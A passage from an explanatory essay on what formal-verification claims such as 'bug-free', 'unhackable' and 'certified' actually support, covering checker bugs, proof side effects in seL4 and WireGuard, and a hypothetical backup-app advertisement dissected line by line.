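Comparator can't check whether the challenge is right. It can also accept a useless answer if the challenge leaves a definition for the supplier to fill in. In the documentation's example, the challenge is to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. A supplier could give "the Riemann hypothesis" as the answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself.

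Comparator also doesn't protect against every bug in Lean. The July 2026 bug behind the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture could get a false theorem past comparator too, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The independent checker nanoda didn't have that bug, but a week-old version of it accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes. Both checkers therefore have to be up to date, and a claim should give the release of each.

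### What a proof does to the product

Murray and van Oorschot point out that developers may change a program, or restrict how people can use it, to make a proof possible, and they call these changes and restrictions "side effects". For example, seL4's confidentiality theorem applies only if the kernel doesn't pass on interrupts, so programs that control devices must repeatedly check the devices instead. A customer might need interrupts and care only about keeping programs out of each other's memory. It would be reasonable to expect a weaker theorem to hold in that case, but as of 2018 nobody had proved one.

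Some changes made to a system for the sake of a proof may help only with the proof and not stop real attacks, and others may do harm. Developers gave seL4 a new scheduler so that they could prove something about stored data, but the scheduler might have opened new timing channels. Researchers studying WireGuard, a protocol for private networks, added a message to it so that they could use standard proof methods. Their proof was therefore about a protocol that nobody had implemented, and outsiders couldn't easily tell what it implied for the real one.

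Murray and van Oorschot present much of this as a thought experiment and don't measure how often side effects outweigh benefits. Their argument is a reason to ask the developers what they changed or switched off for the proof, but it isn't evidence that proofs usually make products worse. Murray and van Oorschot accept that attempting a proof often exposes faults. Apple's work, for instance, revealed a missing step in an early version of its code for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. In rare cases the code could have given wrong results that no existing test would have caught.

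They also mention that the person who signs the order won't lose their job for buying a formally verified product.

### What the phrases could mean

A proof could support each phrase in this table, but usually in a narrower sense than customers have in mind.

| Phrase | The strongest claim a proof could support | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| "Bug-free" | In the model, the program agrees with its specification for every permitted input | What does the specification leave out? |
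| "Unhackable" | In the model, no attacker with stated powers can break the stated security properties | What can the imagined attacker see and do? |
| "Provably secure" | Breaking the modelled system in a stated way would mean solving a problem assumed to be too hard | Is the proof about the design or the program I will run? |
| "Provably safe" | The system never does anything the specification forbids, if the model of its surroundings is right | Who decided what counts as harm? |
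| "Certified" | For a neural network, no change smaller than a stated size alters the answer | Who or what certified it, and for which property? |
| "Guaranteed" | The property, or a limit on the chance of failure, holds whenever the assumptions do | Who checks that the assumptions still hold? |

"Certified" needs care because it also has an ordinary meaning. As a reader of Regehr's blog pointed out, engineers call a system certified when its makers have convinced the relevant authority to approve it. The authority may do so without any formal proof, and it has no role in a robustness certificate.

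### An advertisement, line by line

Suppose a company called Kestrel sells a backup app with this advertisement:

> Kestrel Vault is the first bug-free backup app. AI mathematicians formally verified our code, so your files are unhackable. The Lean proof assistant certifies every release. You will never lose a file, guaranteed.

The company's technical documents describe one theorem. For any key and any file smaller than 4 GB:

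```
decrypt(key, encrypt(key, file)) = file
```

This is about the encryption module in version 2.3, which Kestrel wrote in Lean. The module has 3,100 of the app's 62,000 lines. An AI wrote the specification and the proof, and one Kestrel engineer read the specification. Kestrel has published the proof, but customers now receive version 2.6. Listing the theorem's axioms gives:

```
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, os_decrypt_undoes_encrypt]
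```

The last axiom is Kestrel's own. The module relies on the operating system's encryption functions, and Kestrel has assumed that one undoes the other.

"The first bug-free backup app" fails on the first and fourth questions. The theorem covers one property of 5% of the code, and any of the rest could have bugs, including the part that uploads the files.

"AI mathematicians formally verified our code" is true of one module in an old version. Lean checked the proof, so it doesn't matter that an AI wrote it. But an AI also wrote the specification, which does matter, and having one person inside the company read it is a weak review.

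The theorem gives no support to the claim "So your files are unhackable." Like lean-zip's theorem, it would hold even if both functions left the data unchanged, and then anybody could read the files.

The claim "The Lean proof assistant certifies every release" is false because nobody has run the proof on version 2.6. The wording also makes Lean sound like an authority that has approved the whole app.

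The promise "You will never lose a file, guaranteed" depends on assumptions about the world. The theorem applies only if the customer has the right key and the encrypted file is undamaged, so it doesn't help someone who has forgotten a password or whose disk has failed. The documents don't mention any tests, so a customer should ask whether anyone has tried restoring a backup.

The evidence would support something like this:

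> Lean has checked a proof that the encryption module in Kestrel Vault 2.3 returns the original file when it decrypts an encrypted file smaller than 4 GB with the key used to encrypt it. This assumes that the encrypted file is undamaged and that Lean's compiler and your operating system work correctly. The proof does not show that the encryption keeps your files secret. It does not cover the other 95% of the app, and we have not yet run it on version 2.6. You can download the proof and check it yourself.

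### Fitting it into a sentence

Kestrel's marketing staff would object that nobody will read this, and that customers will buy from a rival that simply advertises its product as "unhackable". They have a point, because careful documents evidently don't stop people from repeating a slogan. Murray and van Oorschot found thousands of web pages linking seL4 with words like "unhackable", even though the second Google result for "seL4 proofs" at the time was a page explaining why the proofs guarantee no such thing. They compare lists of assumptions to the small print in an insurance policy.

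This is a good argument for putting the most important limits in the slogan itself, and keeping the full list for reviewers and large customers. One sentence has room for the essentials:

> [Checker] has checked a proof that [artefact and version] has [property], assuming [the condition most likely to fail]; the proof does not cover [the omission that matters most to users].

Sellers will be tempted to fill the last two gaps with something harmless. Kestrel might mention the 4 GB limit and leave out secrecy, which is the main reason people encrypt their files. The sentence should therefore link to the full list, so that a critic can show that the seller chose badly. For corecrypto, which Apple checked with Isabelle and an analysis tool called SAW, it could read:

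Isabelle and SAW have checked a proof that the ML-KEM code in the May 2026 release of corecrypto computes what the standard requires. The proof assumes that the compiler is correct and does not cover leaks of secret information through timing.
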